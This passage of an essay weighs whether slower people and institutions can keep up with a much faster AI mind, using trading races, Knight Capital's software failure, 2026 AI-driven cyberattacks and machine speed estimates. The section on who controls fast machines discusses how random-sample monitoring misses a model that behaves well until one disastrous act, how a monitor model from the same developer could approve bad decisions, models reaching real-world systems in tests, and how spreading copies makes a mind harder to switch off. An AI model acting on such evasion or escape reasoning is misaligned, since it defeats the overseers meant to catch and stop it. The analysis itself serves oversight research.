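The most direct way to catch up is to buy a faster machine. If the fast mind runs at 365 times human speed and the ministry buys a machine that runs at 100, the lead shrinks from a factor of 365 to one of 3.65. If Deutsch is right that technology can supply whatever speed a brain lacks, this is possible in principle. In practice, somebody has to sell the ministry the machine at a price it can afford, and it may arrive late. Britain's AI Security Institute found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by four to seven months on computer security tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. These figures measure ability rather than speed, but if fast machines spread at a similar rate, their first owner would have at least four months without a rival, or about 120 years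 of subjective time at 365 times human speed.

Rivals can divide the work among more people without any new technology. The fast mind does 8,760 hours of thinking in a day, and 1,095 officials working eight hours each would match that total. They could check the treaty for contradictions or look up precedents as quickly as the fast mind. But they could not work through a chain of proposals and replies any sooner than one official, because each step depends on the one before. Grace also notes in *Superintelligence 5* that a group usually has to devote more resources to communication between its parts. Almost 600,000 pairs of officials might need to talk to each other, while the fast mind only has to remember what it thought earlier.

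The employee in Grace's chewing-gum example can stop a thief at once because Target decided in advance how to respond. Grace thinks Target was probably much smarter about setting up its procedures than any one person would have been. The thief may have had more time to plan than the employee has had to react, but the firm has had at least as long to prepare. A ministry can similarly prepare by instructing its negotiators never to accept certain clauses and never to sign a draft on the day it arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends something similar for society as a whole, because AI may bring problems faster than human institutions can deliberate about them.

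Standing rules cover only foreseen moves, and they also stay the same while the opponent studies them. A fast mind that knows the ministry's instructions can spend years looking for a case they don't cover, just as it looked for a loophole in the treaty. The ministry could close every such gap by refusing anything its rules don't expressly permit, but it would then also refuse many harmless and useful proposals.

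The remaining method is to slow the arena, the place where moves take effect. A ministry does this by announcing that no treaty takes effect for three weeks. The delay is a good defence against fast action, since the fast mind can't sign a treaty and exploit it before anyone has read it. But it is a poor defence against long preparation, because at a factor of 365, three weeks gives the mind 21 more years to plan. Delays also require control of the arena. If another country offers to sign immediately, the fast mind may negotiate there.

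### The race for a stale price

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, comes close to a contest of pure speed. Suppose a firm called a market maker offers to sell a share at £10.01 and to buy it at £9.99, earning the difference when ordinary investors trade. Then a related price jumps, and everyone watching can tell that the share is now worth £10.05. The market maker tries to cancel its stale offer to sell at £10.01, while other firms send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive, so if a buyer's order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer makes 4p a share at the market maker's expense.

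Everyone in this race has seen the same news and knows what to do, so nobody needs better judgement. If ten equally fast firms are trying to buy, the market maker has only one chance in eleven of cancelling its offer in time. It recovers its losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors bear the cost.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two investments that track the same index of American shares, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. The two prices move almost together over a minute, but their movements over a millisecond are nearly unrelated, because a change in one takes time to reach the other. A trader who sees the gap first can buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds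 in 2011. Competition made traders faster over those years, but the profit on a typical opportunity hardly changed.

Trading firms kept up with faster rivals by buying the same speed. Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round-trip time for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders had to pay for the new cable to stay competitive, and soon afterwards for even faster microwave links. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated the total profit available from this one pair of investments at about $75 million a year. Firms that matched their rivals' speed stopped losing to them, but neither side gained a lasting lead.

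Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later measured the races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race, so they obtained the London Stock Exchange's records of every message, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. For the 100 largest companies on the exchange, they found about one race per minute in each share. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses, so a few specialists could evidently buy the same speed, but not every firm could.

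A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a light, at least 20,000 times as long as the most common race between high-frequency traders. Writers on speed superintelligence imagine a gap of this size, yet the slow investors have not lost control of anything. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that the races cost them about 0.005 per cent of what they trade, or $50 on every million dollars. The average race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest step by which the price can move. These sums still added up to roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

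Fast trading is fairly good evidence that an enormous advantage in speed can produce a small advantage in outcomes. But it is evidence about fast reactions, since a trading program cannot plan, let alone spend subjective years planning how to take over the exchange. The fast firms also compete mostly with each other, and they spend much of their profits on staying fast. A single firm with no fast rivals might have kept far more.

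### Slowing a market down

Exchanges set the rules of trading, so they can decide how much of an advantage speed gives. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. Traders call this a speed bump. Some orders on IEX follow the market price automatically, and the exchange updates them without this delay. When the market price jumps, IEX can correct these orders before a fast trader can exploit the old price. The delay is far too short for a person to notice, but it is much longer than most of the races in London.

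Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a larger change, in which an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry them all out together at a single price. Ten firms that wanted the stale offer at £10.01 would have to outbid one another, which would push the price up towards £10.05 and remove the profit. Being first would also hardly matter. If the auctions are τ seconds apart and one trader is δ seconds faster than another, the faster one gains an advantage only from news that arrives in the last δ seconds before an auction, which is a fraction δ/τ of the time. For a lead of 10 millionths of a second and an auction every tenth of a second, that fraction is 1 in 10,000.

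The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran on auctions held every few seconds until March 2020, when it changed to continuous trading. Its experience shows that a large market can work without rewarding tiny differences in speed, though its operator may later decide to speed it up.

Circuit breakers, which stop trading after a large price movement, give people time to think. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. According to a joint report by the country's two market regulators, fast traders passed futures contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in one period of about 14 seconds while increasing their combined holdings by only about 200. The Chicago exchange then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The contract's price stopped falling and soon began to recover.

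| Measure | Delay | Compared with a race of 10 millionths of a second |
|---|---|---|
| IEX speed bump | 350 millionths of a second | 35 times as long |
| Proposed auction interval | 0.1 seconds | 10,000 times as long |
| Chicago pause in 2010 | 5 seconds | 500,000 times as long |
| First pause when the main US share index falls 7 per cent | 15 minutes | 90 million times as long |

The five-second pause covered only the futures contract. Many individual shares kept falling elsewhere, and a few sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from what the shares had been worth minutes before. The slow side could repair some of the damage it had failed to prevent because the records were complete and the exchanges could reverse sales. It could not have done so if the fast side had used the five seconds to destroy something.

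### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Speed can also harm those who pursue it. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of an error in its own software. According to an account published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission the following year, a technician had failed to install a new program on one of Knight's eight trading servers. An unused function on that server began sending orders without tracking which earlier ones had been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

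The system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new program from the seven servers that were working properly. This made matters worse because the old function then ran on those servers too. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute while its engineers worked out what was wrong. Outside investors rescued Knight within days, and it merged with a competitor the next year.

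A fast mind with human judgement might have noticed the mistake within a fraction of a second, which Knight's program could not do. The episode is therefore weak evidence against fast thinking, and better evidence about the risks of matching a fast rival with machines that slower people supervise. An automatic limit on the total value of its holdings could have stopped Knight's system early. The firm could have set this standing rule without foreseeing the particular error, as long as it recognised that an error might produce enormous purchases.

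### Faster attacks on familiar weaknesses

Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 provide a harder test, because the attackers were trying to do damage and did not have to follow an exchange's rules. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had not seen attackers exploit any new weaknesses. Their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, used tools already available to a typical attacker. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency's view that the change was in how quickly, persistently and cheaply attackers could work. Some victims temporarily lost services, and in other cases the attackers gained a foothold in the victim's systems.

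This is about as close as recent events come to a test of greater speed with an attacker's methods unchanged. It is not a clean test, because low prices also let attackers run many agents at once, which is a separate advantage. Speed and numbers together remove the protection that organisations used to get from an attacker's limited time. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems connected to the internet and one of them has a known fault. An intruder with time to examine ten has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, while one with time to examine all of them is sure to find it.

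Judging by Japan's figures, the change may have been sudden. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month of unauthorised access to personal data from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts September's total at 303, so the daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October, from 10 to 52. The regulator received 1,256 reports in the whole of the previous financial year.

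The increase cannot all be attributed to faster attackers. Companies have to report a breach within a few days of discovering it, which may be long after it happened. *Double Trouble* also notes that one attack on a cloud provider, which runs computer systems for other firms, can affect many companies. People think AI helped with many of the breaches, but the regulator's totals do not separate those from the rest. However, Xinhua points out that the data leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number may be higher.

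The slower side also took time to notice the rise in exploitation, and delays and emergency measures are of little use to an organisation until it knows it needs them. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of weaknesses that software makers were finding, as Martin reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026). Three weeks later, the agency dated a marked rise to September.

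### How defenders kept up

Defenders have also used AI to work faster. Martin reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update, and that the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, according to Whitehouse. AI helped find many of these weaknesses before attackers used them. The British government has also set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents meant to detect and block attacks at machine speed.

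A fix protects a system only once it is installed. *When AI leaves the lab*, which describes a trial of AI models in the British government's own computer security, concludes that "finding isn't the same as fixing". People still had to review each fault, decide which were urgent and prepare a repair, so their speed limited how fast faults were fixed, much as it did when Anthropic's engineers reviewed code. Whitehouse also quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that faster patching could cause failures if firms cannot test changes safely.

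Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, explained that attackers find it easier to hand work to AI because an attacker's program can usually detect whether it has succeeded, while a defender may never know whether a precaution worked. Mistakes also do more harm to the defender, Martin writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), because a bad repair can shut down the system it was supposed to protect, while a failed attack does the attacker little harm. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Two sides with identical machines may then act at different speeds, because only the defender has to wait for a person's approval.

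Defenders have an advantage of their own, which the NCSC thinks will last if they use it well. They own the systems under attack, so they can watch them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. They can also prepare before an attack begins. The agency said organisations could have prevented nearly everything it had seen by following established good practice. It also said the agents were easy to detect, though later versions may not be.

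If that is right, most victims needed to have applied decisions worked out years earlier, as the shop did with its doors and staff, rather than to have had faster machines. So the autumn attacks support the claim that slower organisations *can* match faster attackers with familiar methods, but give less support to the claim that they *will*, because many had not followed advice that was available before September. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap". An organisation can get away with this for a long time when attackers are too busy to find every fault.

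Some preparation works even against attacks that the defender did not foresee. In *Frontier AI*, New Zealand's NCSC tells organisations to assume that an intruder will get in, and to plan for detecting the intrusion and recovering their data. A backup kept out of an attacker's reach restores files no matter how the attacker destroyed them, though it cannot make stolen files secret again.

### The step up in December

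On 1 December the NCSC issued a stronger warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It followed a test in which AI models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers had left no deliberate way in, unlike in an earlier, easier test. They also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

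| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models seem to differ in speed, since both always succeeded and the newer one took a little over a third as long. Speed doesn't explain the difference between them and GPT-5.6 Sol, because running Sol three times faster would presumably only have made it fail sooner. Constantin adds that the successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

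These results make cyberattacks a weaker test of speed alone. Until November, the NCSC could describe the problem as attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses faster. An attacker with the newer models might also find routes that defenders had never considered, which requires better thinking, or at least more skill. If attacks become much more successful in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase comes from speed. The autumn attacks remain useful evidence because attackers were still relying on known weaknesses, and the NCSC's report on them came out a week before the new results.

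Zero Energy was also a hard test of standing rules, because nobody was watching the network or responding to the intruder. Precautions that followed much of the best current advice failed in all 23 completed runs against the Astra models. But a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and the network was smaller than most real ones. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency's caution that the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The agency did think it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks.

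The NCSC expects defenders to be able to detect such attacks, but they must also respond in time. At the median time of 15.4 hours, an intrusion that began at 6 pm on Friday would be complete by 9:30 am on Saturday. A company with staff on duty overnight might stop it. One that checks its alarms on Monday would be two days late. The agency now advises organisations to install urgent fixes within hours instead of days, monitor their systems continuously and disconnect anything that doesn't need the internet, which removes it from the environment where attackers benefit from speed. It also expects freely available models to reach a similar level during 2027, so organisations have some months to make these changes at human speed.

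### Who controls the fast machines

The main reply to the case for matching is that it may hold between rival owners of machines but fail between people and AI. People cannot take part in a race that lasts 10 millionths of a second, so they have to trust software to race for them. When two banks do this, each bank's software serves its owner, and the contest is still between the banks. But if the opponent is an AI system with its own aims, people who delegate their defence to a similar system may be relying on one that shares those aims.

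Trust here covers both competence and loyalty. Knight Capital's software made errors, and Chismon's worry about automatic repairs also concerns mistakes, so neither case involved a machine working against its owner. There is some evidence that capable systems go where their operators did not intend. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. That shows a failure of control, but not that the models planned to defeat their testers.

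People could check a sample of what their machine does. Suppose a ministry's machine makes 10,000 decisions a day and an official can review 30 of them, chosen at random. If 1 per cent of the decisions are disloyal, the official has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing one on the first day and is almost certain to see one within a month. But if the machine behaves perfectly until the day it makes one disastrous decision, the official has only a 0.3 per cent chance of reviewing that decision. Reviewing every decision before it takes effect would be safer, but it would slow the ministry to the official's speed.

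A second machine could review all 10,000 decisions without slowing the first. This would help a good deal if the second machine had different weaknesses and no reason to cooperate with the first. It would help much less if both came from the same developer and had learned the same bad habits, because the second might approve the decisions people most needed to hear about.

Some fast defences don't require this kind of trust. IEX's coil of cable, a circuit breaker and a lock have no aims. People can take their time inspecting such devices, which then act without waiting for a human. But they handle only the situations their designers had in mind. A defender who wants a machine that can respond to new moves needs one that can think, and must again consider whether it will be loyal.

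This gives people a reason to slow the arena instead of trying to keep up. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger AI model could help build the next one. People could use the wait to test the model before relying on its work. A mind that ran 365 times faster than a human throughout the wait would have 60 to 90 subjective years, which it could spend planning, much as the fast negotiator uses a ministry's three-week delay. It would have no extra time if the developer switched it off between tests.

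The 90-day wait would work only where a government could enforce it. A company outside the government's reach could let its own model start on the next one immediately and gain a 90-day lead. Within the government's reach, people could enforce the wait without thinking any faster than they do now, provided they knew which models were running and could stop them.

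## How much faster than people a machine could think

Estimates of how much faster than people a machine could think range from about 10 times to 10 million times, mostly because they compare different things. Critch gets 10 million by comparing a transistor, the tiny switch in a computer chip, with a brain cell. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 100 is for how fast a whole AI system takes in information and acts, and Greenblatt and Lifland use a factor of 50 for their automated researchers. A machine's speed advantage is much smaller for a finished piece of research than for a single switch.

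### From switches to thoughts

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their figure of 10,000 in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons (brain cells) fire only about 100 times a second. That gives a ratio of 10 million, the same as Critch's. They then suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike, meaning one firing of a neuron:

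1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares chose the figure of 1,000 to be generous to the brain. In the simplest model of a brain, each neuron is either firing or not, and fixed circuits determine which neurons fire next. A device like that would run at the full speed of its transistors, but Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it probably couldn't do a brain's work, because real spikes vary in strength and fixed circuits can't learn. So they allow hundreds of transistors to record the strength of each spike, and 1,000 successive changes as other signals alter it along its path.

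The calculation leaves out how a neuron decides whether to fire. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if this took well over a thousand steps in series, since biology tends to do things in parallel. If it took another thousand steps, the machine's speed advantage would fall to a factor of 5,000, so the omission matters less than it might seem.

A bigger assumption is that somebody could build the machine. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. At 300 transistors each, just recording their states would take about 26 trillion transistors, or more than 300 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. Those chips would have to exchange signals, and at 10,000 times human speed the machine would have a millionth of a second to do what a brain does in a hundredth of a second. According to *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), one message between neighbouring chips takes about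 that long at best. The connections between today's chips are therefore too slow for a factor of 10,000, even if the transistors are fast enough.

Heat is another common objection, because doing the same work 10,000 times faster takes 10,000 times the power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so an equally efficient machine would need 200 kilowatts at 10,000 times human speed and 200 megawatts at 10 million times. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI researcher that needs a fifth of an H100 to think at human speed. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so this researcher would need about 1.4 megawatts at 10,000 times human speed, which a data centre could easily supply. At 10 million times, it would need 1.4 gigawatts, the output of a large power station. Engineers also have to leave room for cooling, so signals have further to travel.

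Yudkowsky and Soares say that the laws of physics permit minds tens of thousands of times faster than people, if not millions or billions. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information among the limits on any superintelligence, but don't calculate a speed-up from them. A machine running 10,000 times faster than a brain would do a hundredth of a second of brain activity in a millionth of a second. Light travels 300 metres in that time, so it would not hold back a machine that fitted into one building. At a billion times, light would travel only three millimetres during the same amount of thinking, so the machine would have to be about the size of a lentil or do most of its thinking in parts that rarely exchanged information.

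### Why language models are slower than their chips

Present AI systems don't imitate individual spikes, so the neuron calculation is a poor guide to their speed. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. To produce a token, the model passes numbers through a stack of layers in order. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with four successive multiplications, so each token takes 320 steps in series.

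Reading from memory is slower still. The chips have to fetch the model's 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for each token it produces. At two bytes per parameter, an H100 reading at top speed would take about 42 milliseconds, even if all the parameters fit in its memory. The arithmetic for one user's token would take only about 0.14 milliseconds, so the chip would spend more than 99 per cent of its time waiting for memory.

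Dividing the parameters among several chips shortens the reading, but the chips then have to combine their results after every step. In a simple version of Erdil's model, the time per token for Llama 3 70B on *N* chips, in thousandths of a second, is roughly

0.64 × (√*N* − 1) + 42/*N*.

The left-hand term is the time spent on messages, which grows with the number of chips, and the right-hand term is the reading time, which shrinks as chips are added.

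| Chips | Time on messages (thousandths of a second) | Time reading memory (thousandths of a second) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | about 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | about 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 0.4 | about 160 |

Beyond 26 chips, extra hardware makes the model slower, so this design can't exceed about 235 tokens per second no matter how much its owner spends. Erdil's fuller calculation gives maximum speeds of between 106 and 215 tokens per second for five well-known models. Those figures already include speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. This can halve the time per token.

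Faster memory produces a less than proportional gain in model speed. Erdil estimates that doubling memory speed cuts the time per token by about 20 per cent at most. Chips from the company Groq read memory up to 24 times as fast as an H100, but served models only two to three times as fast. Speed also falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Across three generations of Nvidia chips, speed at a given cost rose by about 25 per cent per generation. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about ten generations.

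Memory becomes the main limit when a model works on a long text, because for each new token it has to reread stored data about everything that came before. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), which compared the running costs of translation models with and without reasoning, also attributes the rise in costs with longer outputs to memory. In Erdil's example, the model Mistral Large 2 has to read 36 billion bytes of stored data per token once its text reaches 100,000 tokens. A subjective year of continuous inner speech would come to about 100 million tokens. A fast mind built like this could not reread the whole year for each new token, and would have to work from summaries of its earlier thinking.

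A different design might escape these limits. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to run a model of a given ability about threefold each year. If all of that saving came from using fewer parameters, Erdil's square-root rule would make such a model about 1.7 times faster each year, or 15 times faster in five years. This is optimistic, because some of the savings come from elsewhere. Some developers also build models that refine many words at once instead of writing them in order, which directly reduces the number of steps that must run one after another.

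### How fast models were in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how quickly models produce text once they start. The table gives some results from its *LLM Leaderboard* in autumn 2026, along with its score for each model's ability. The last column compares each model's output speed with speech at 150 words a minute, counting a token as three-quarters of a word.

| Model and setting | Ability score | Tokens per second | Compared with speech |
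|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | 89 | 27 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 59 | 94 | 28 times |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | 67 | 20 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | 235 | 71 times |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 14 | 428 | 128 times |
| Celeris-1 | none given | 1,581 | 474 times |

The best models in 2026 produced words 20 to 30 times as fast as a person speaks. Most faster models were much less able, so buyers usually had to give up quality to get more speed.

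Speech is only a rough stand-in for thought. People also think in pictures and hunches, and a model may use thousands of words to work out something a person sees at a glance. In these tests, Opus 5.5 at its highest setting took 627 seconds to begin its answer, long enough to write about 44,000 words at 94 tokens per second.

The time a model takes to finish a whole task is closer to what a strategist would care about. A later edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring model, took 41.5 minutes per task at its highest setting. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a much weaker model, took 51.4 minutes. The leaderboard has no times for people on the same tasks, so these figures don't show how the models' speed compares with people's.

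METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on its tasks, which are mostly in software. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete. METR gives no exact ratio because an agent's time varies so much with the company running the model and the software around it. Much of the gain comes from taking fewer actions, since an agent often writes a program in one go and has less to look up. The comparison may overstate the agents' advantage, because the people METR times are new to each project, and somebody who already knew the code would finish sooner.

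A speedup of "several times" is well short of 20 or 30 times. Part of the gap could come from waiting for programs to run, which faster thinking doesn't shorten (an example of Amdahl's law). If a model thinks 25 times as fast as a person, but 17 per cent of the person's time on a task is spent waiting, the model finishes the task only about five times as fast. Models may also use more words than people need for the same work. METR's data can't separate the two explanations.

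METR's best-known measurement, the 50 per cent time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. It does not measure the model's speed. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and it would have been the same whether the model finished such tasks in ten minutes or two days. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a longer horizon shows that a model can get through a longer chain of work.

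Customers can pay for extra speed. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude* that day that it cost six times the normal price. Anthropic said it ran at 2.5 times the usual speed. Anthropic's documentation later listed fast output at $150 per million tokens for Opus 4.7 and $50 for Opus 4.8. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, fast mode for that model ran at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price, at $80 per million output tokens instead of $40. Running it continuously cost about five times as much per hour as the normal service, down from 15 times in February, but its speed relative to the normal service had not increased.

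### Fewer fast minds or more slow ones

An owner with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more AIs and running them faster. Greenblatt and Lifland's imaginary AutomatedCorp uses the equivalent of 2 million H100s to run its AI researchers. That would support 10 million researchers at human speed or 200,000 at 50 times human speed, with each fast one using about ten chips. If the tradeoff stayed proportional, the same chips could run 1,000 researchers at 10,000 times human speed.

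Their factor of 50 includes a threefold allowance for round-the-clock work, so it isn't directly comparable with Yudkowsky and Soares's 10,000. Without that allowance, it would be about 17 at most. The best models of 2026 already produced words slightly faster than that.

The exchange between copies and speed doesn't stay one for one, either. Greenblatt and Lifland note that they ignore the efficiency gained by running an AI more slowly, and Erdil's figures suggest that this gain can be very large. For Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model than the one above, Erdil's efficient arrangement uses eight chips to serve 58 users at once, each at 61 tokens per second. The fastest possible arrangement uses 48 chips to serve one user at 122 tokens per second. The same 48 chips can therefore run either 348 copies of the model or one copy that is twice as fast.

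| Arrangement on 48 chips | Copies | Tokens per second for each | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 348 | 61 | $1.31 |
| Fastest possible | 1 | 122 | about $220 |

The cheap arrangement saves money because the chips can use each parameter they fetch for all 58 users. The fastest arrangement gives up that saving to gain the last bit of speed, and settings in between cost far less than the fastest. Anthropic's fast mode is evidently nowhere near the fastest arrangement.

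Growth in computing power will probably also increase the number of AI copies more than their speed. Genewein and colleagues describe a scenario in which the world's effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows ten-billion-fold in a decade. For every copy of an AI system running today, there could then be more copies than there are people. Erdil's model gives no reason to expect any one of them to be even a thousand times faster.

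An owner can speed up, slow down or pause a program at any time. A company negotiating with a ministry could run a few fast copies to work through a chain of proposals and replies, then use the same chips to run thousands of slower copies to check the final text. The ministry can't do this with its officials, because nobody can merge a hundred of them into one who thinks a hundred times faster.

### Delay between fast minds

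A faster mind experiences every delay as longer, in proportion to its speed-up factor. The table shows this for a reply that takes a tenth of a second and for a message's round trip from Chicago to New York on the traders' cable, which takes 13 thousandths of a second.

| Speed-up factor | A reply in 0.1 seconds | Chicago to New York and back |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 0.13 seconds |
| 50 | 5 seconds | 0.65 seconds |
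| 1,000 | about 1.7 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 10,000 | about 17 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | about 28 hours | about 3.6 hours |

At the lower factors, this delay is a nuisance at most. At a factor of 10,000, two minds on different continents would have to work together through something like an exchange of letters. They could divide a job in advance and compare results afterwards, but they would lose most of the benefit of talking a problem through.

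In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future society and economy of "ems", or software copies of human brains. His typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a person. Hanson expects most ems to crowd into a few very dense cities, because distance slows cooperation, and to deal mainly with others who run at their own speed. For two minds to get replies within what feels like a tenth of a second, the speed of light requires them to be within 15 kilometres of each other at 1,000 times human speed, 1.5 kilometres at 10,000 times and 15 metres at a million times. Real networks are slower than light, so the actual limits would be shorter.

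Greater speed would make a mind a more formidable planner, but it would also make it harder for the mind to spread out as protection against opponents. Copies on several continents would be hard to switch off, but they could not think together at full speed. If they ran 10,000 times faster than a human, a message round trip of 0.2 seconds would seem to take more than half an hour, so a copy might have to act on a sudden change before hearing from the others. Copies in one building could cooperate closely, but a single power cut would stop them all. At 50 times human speed, the same round trip would seem to take ten seconds, and the mind could spread out with little loss of coordination.

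### Who could have the speed

In late 2026, much of the available speed was sold publicly. Anthropic offered Fable 5.2's fast mode on its own platform and through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so a ministry willing to pay double could run the model as fast as any other customer.

A developer can still use a faster model before anyone else does. When Anthropic released its original fast mode, it said its teams had already been building with the faster model (quoted by Willison). Developers also restrict access to their most capable systems. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for selected users only, with plans to widen access later, because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic could restrict an unusually fast model in the same way, or not announce it.

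On present hardware, a rich owner can't get very far ahead in speed. Erdil's fastest arrangement for Llama 3.1 405B needs only 48 chips, which would cost about $96 an hour at the rental price he assumes. A company with 2 million chips could run far more copies but could not make any one of them much faster. A small country could afford the same top speed for the same model. The model itself is harder to obtain. The best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's autumn leaderboard, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, generated 165 tokens per second, nearly twice as fast as Opus 5.5, but scored 33 for ability against Opus's 59.

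A developer that built chips with a model's circuits fixed in place, similar to those in Yudkowsky and Soares's thought experiment, might gain a speedup of hundreds or thousands of times that no rival could rent. It could keep that lead until a rival designed and manufactured similar chips. Chip factories run on calendar time, so that could take years, during which the owner of the fast chips would have centuries or more of subjective time.

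A buyer of ordinary service faces a more immediate risk, because the seller can withdraw it. In 2026, Anthropic apologized to customers for the loss of access to Claude Fable 5, then announced that access had returned. A ministry that lost its rented model during a negotiation would be back to thinking at human speed by the next morning. It could guard against this by keeping an open-weight model on its own chips, which would still be fast but would give weaker advice.

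## Whether speed can be turned into better judgement

The owner of a fast machine could have it spend its subjective centuries designing a mind with better judgement instead of working on the treaty. The owner could then send that mind to negotiate with the ministry.

Bostrom claims that the three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, which includes what a mind could do by first building something more capable. This claim depends on the possibility of turning speed into better judgement. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises the argument, each form could eventually lead to the others. If so, a fast mind would lack better judgement only temporarily, and officials who read people better than it did would lose that advantage once its successor arrived.

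The claim has no time limit, however. Bostrom puts present-day humanity in the same class, provided that people can eventually build some form of superintelligence. By that standard, the ministry's officials have as much indirect reach as the fast mind, but who will get their way in this year's negotiations depends on how long it takes to turn speed into judgement.

### Research at high speed

One way to turn speed into better judgement is to do AI research. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument doesn't quite fit a mind that is only faster, because such a mind is no better at designing machines than people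 are. But people with ordinary judgement have been improving AI for decades, and a mind that did the same thinking in less time could make the same improvements sooner.

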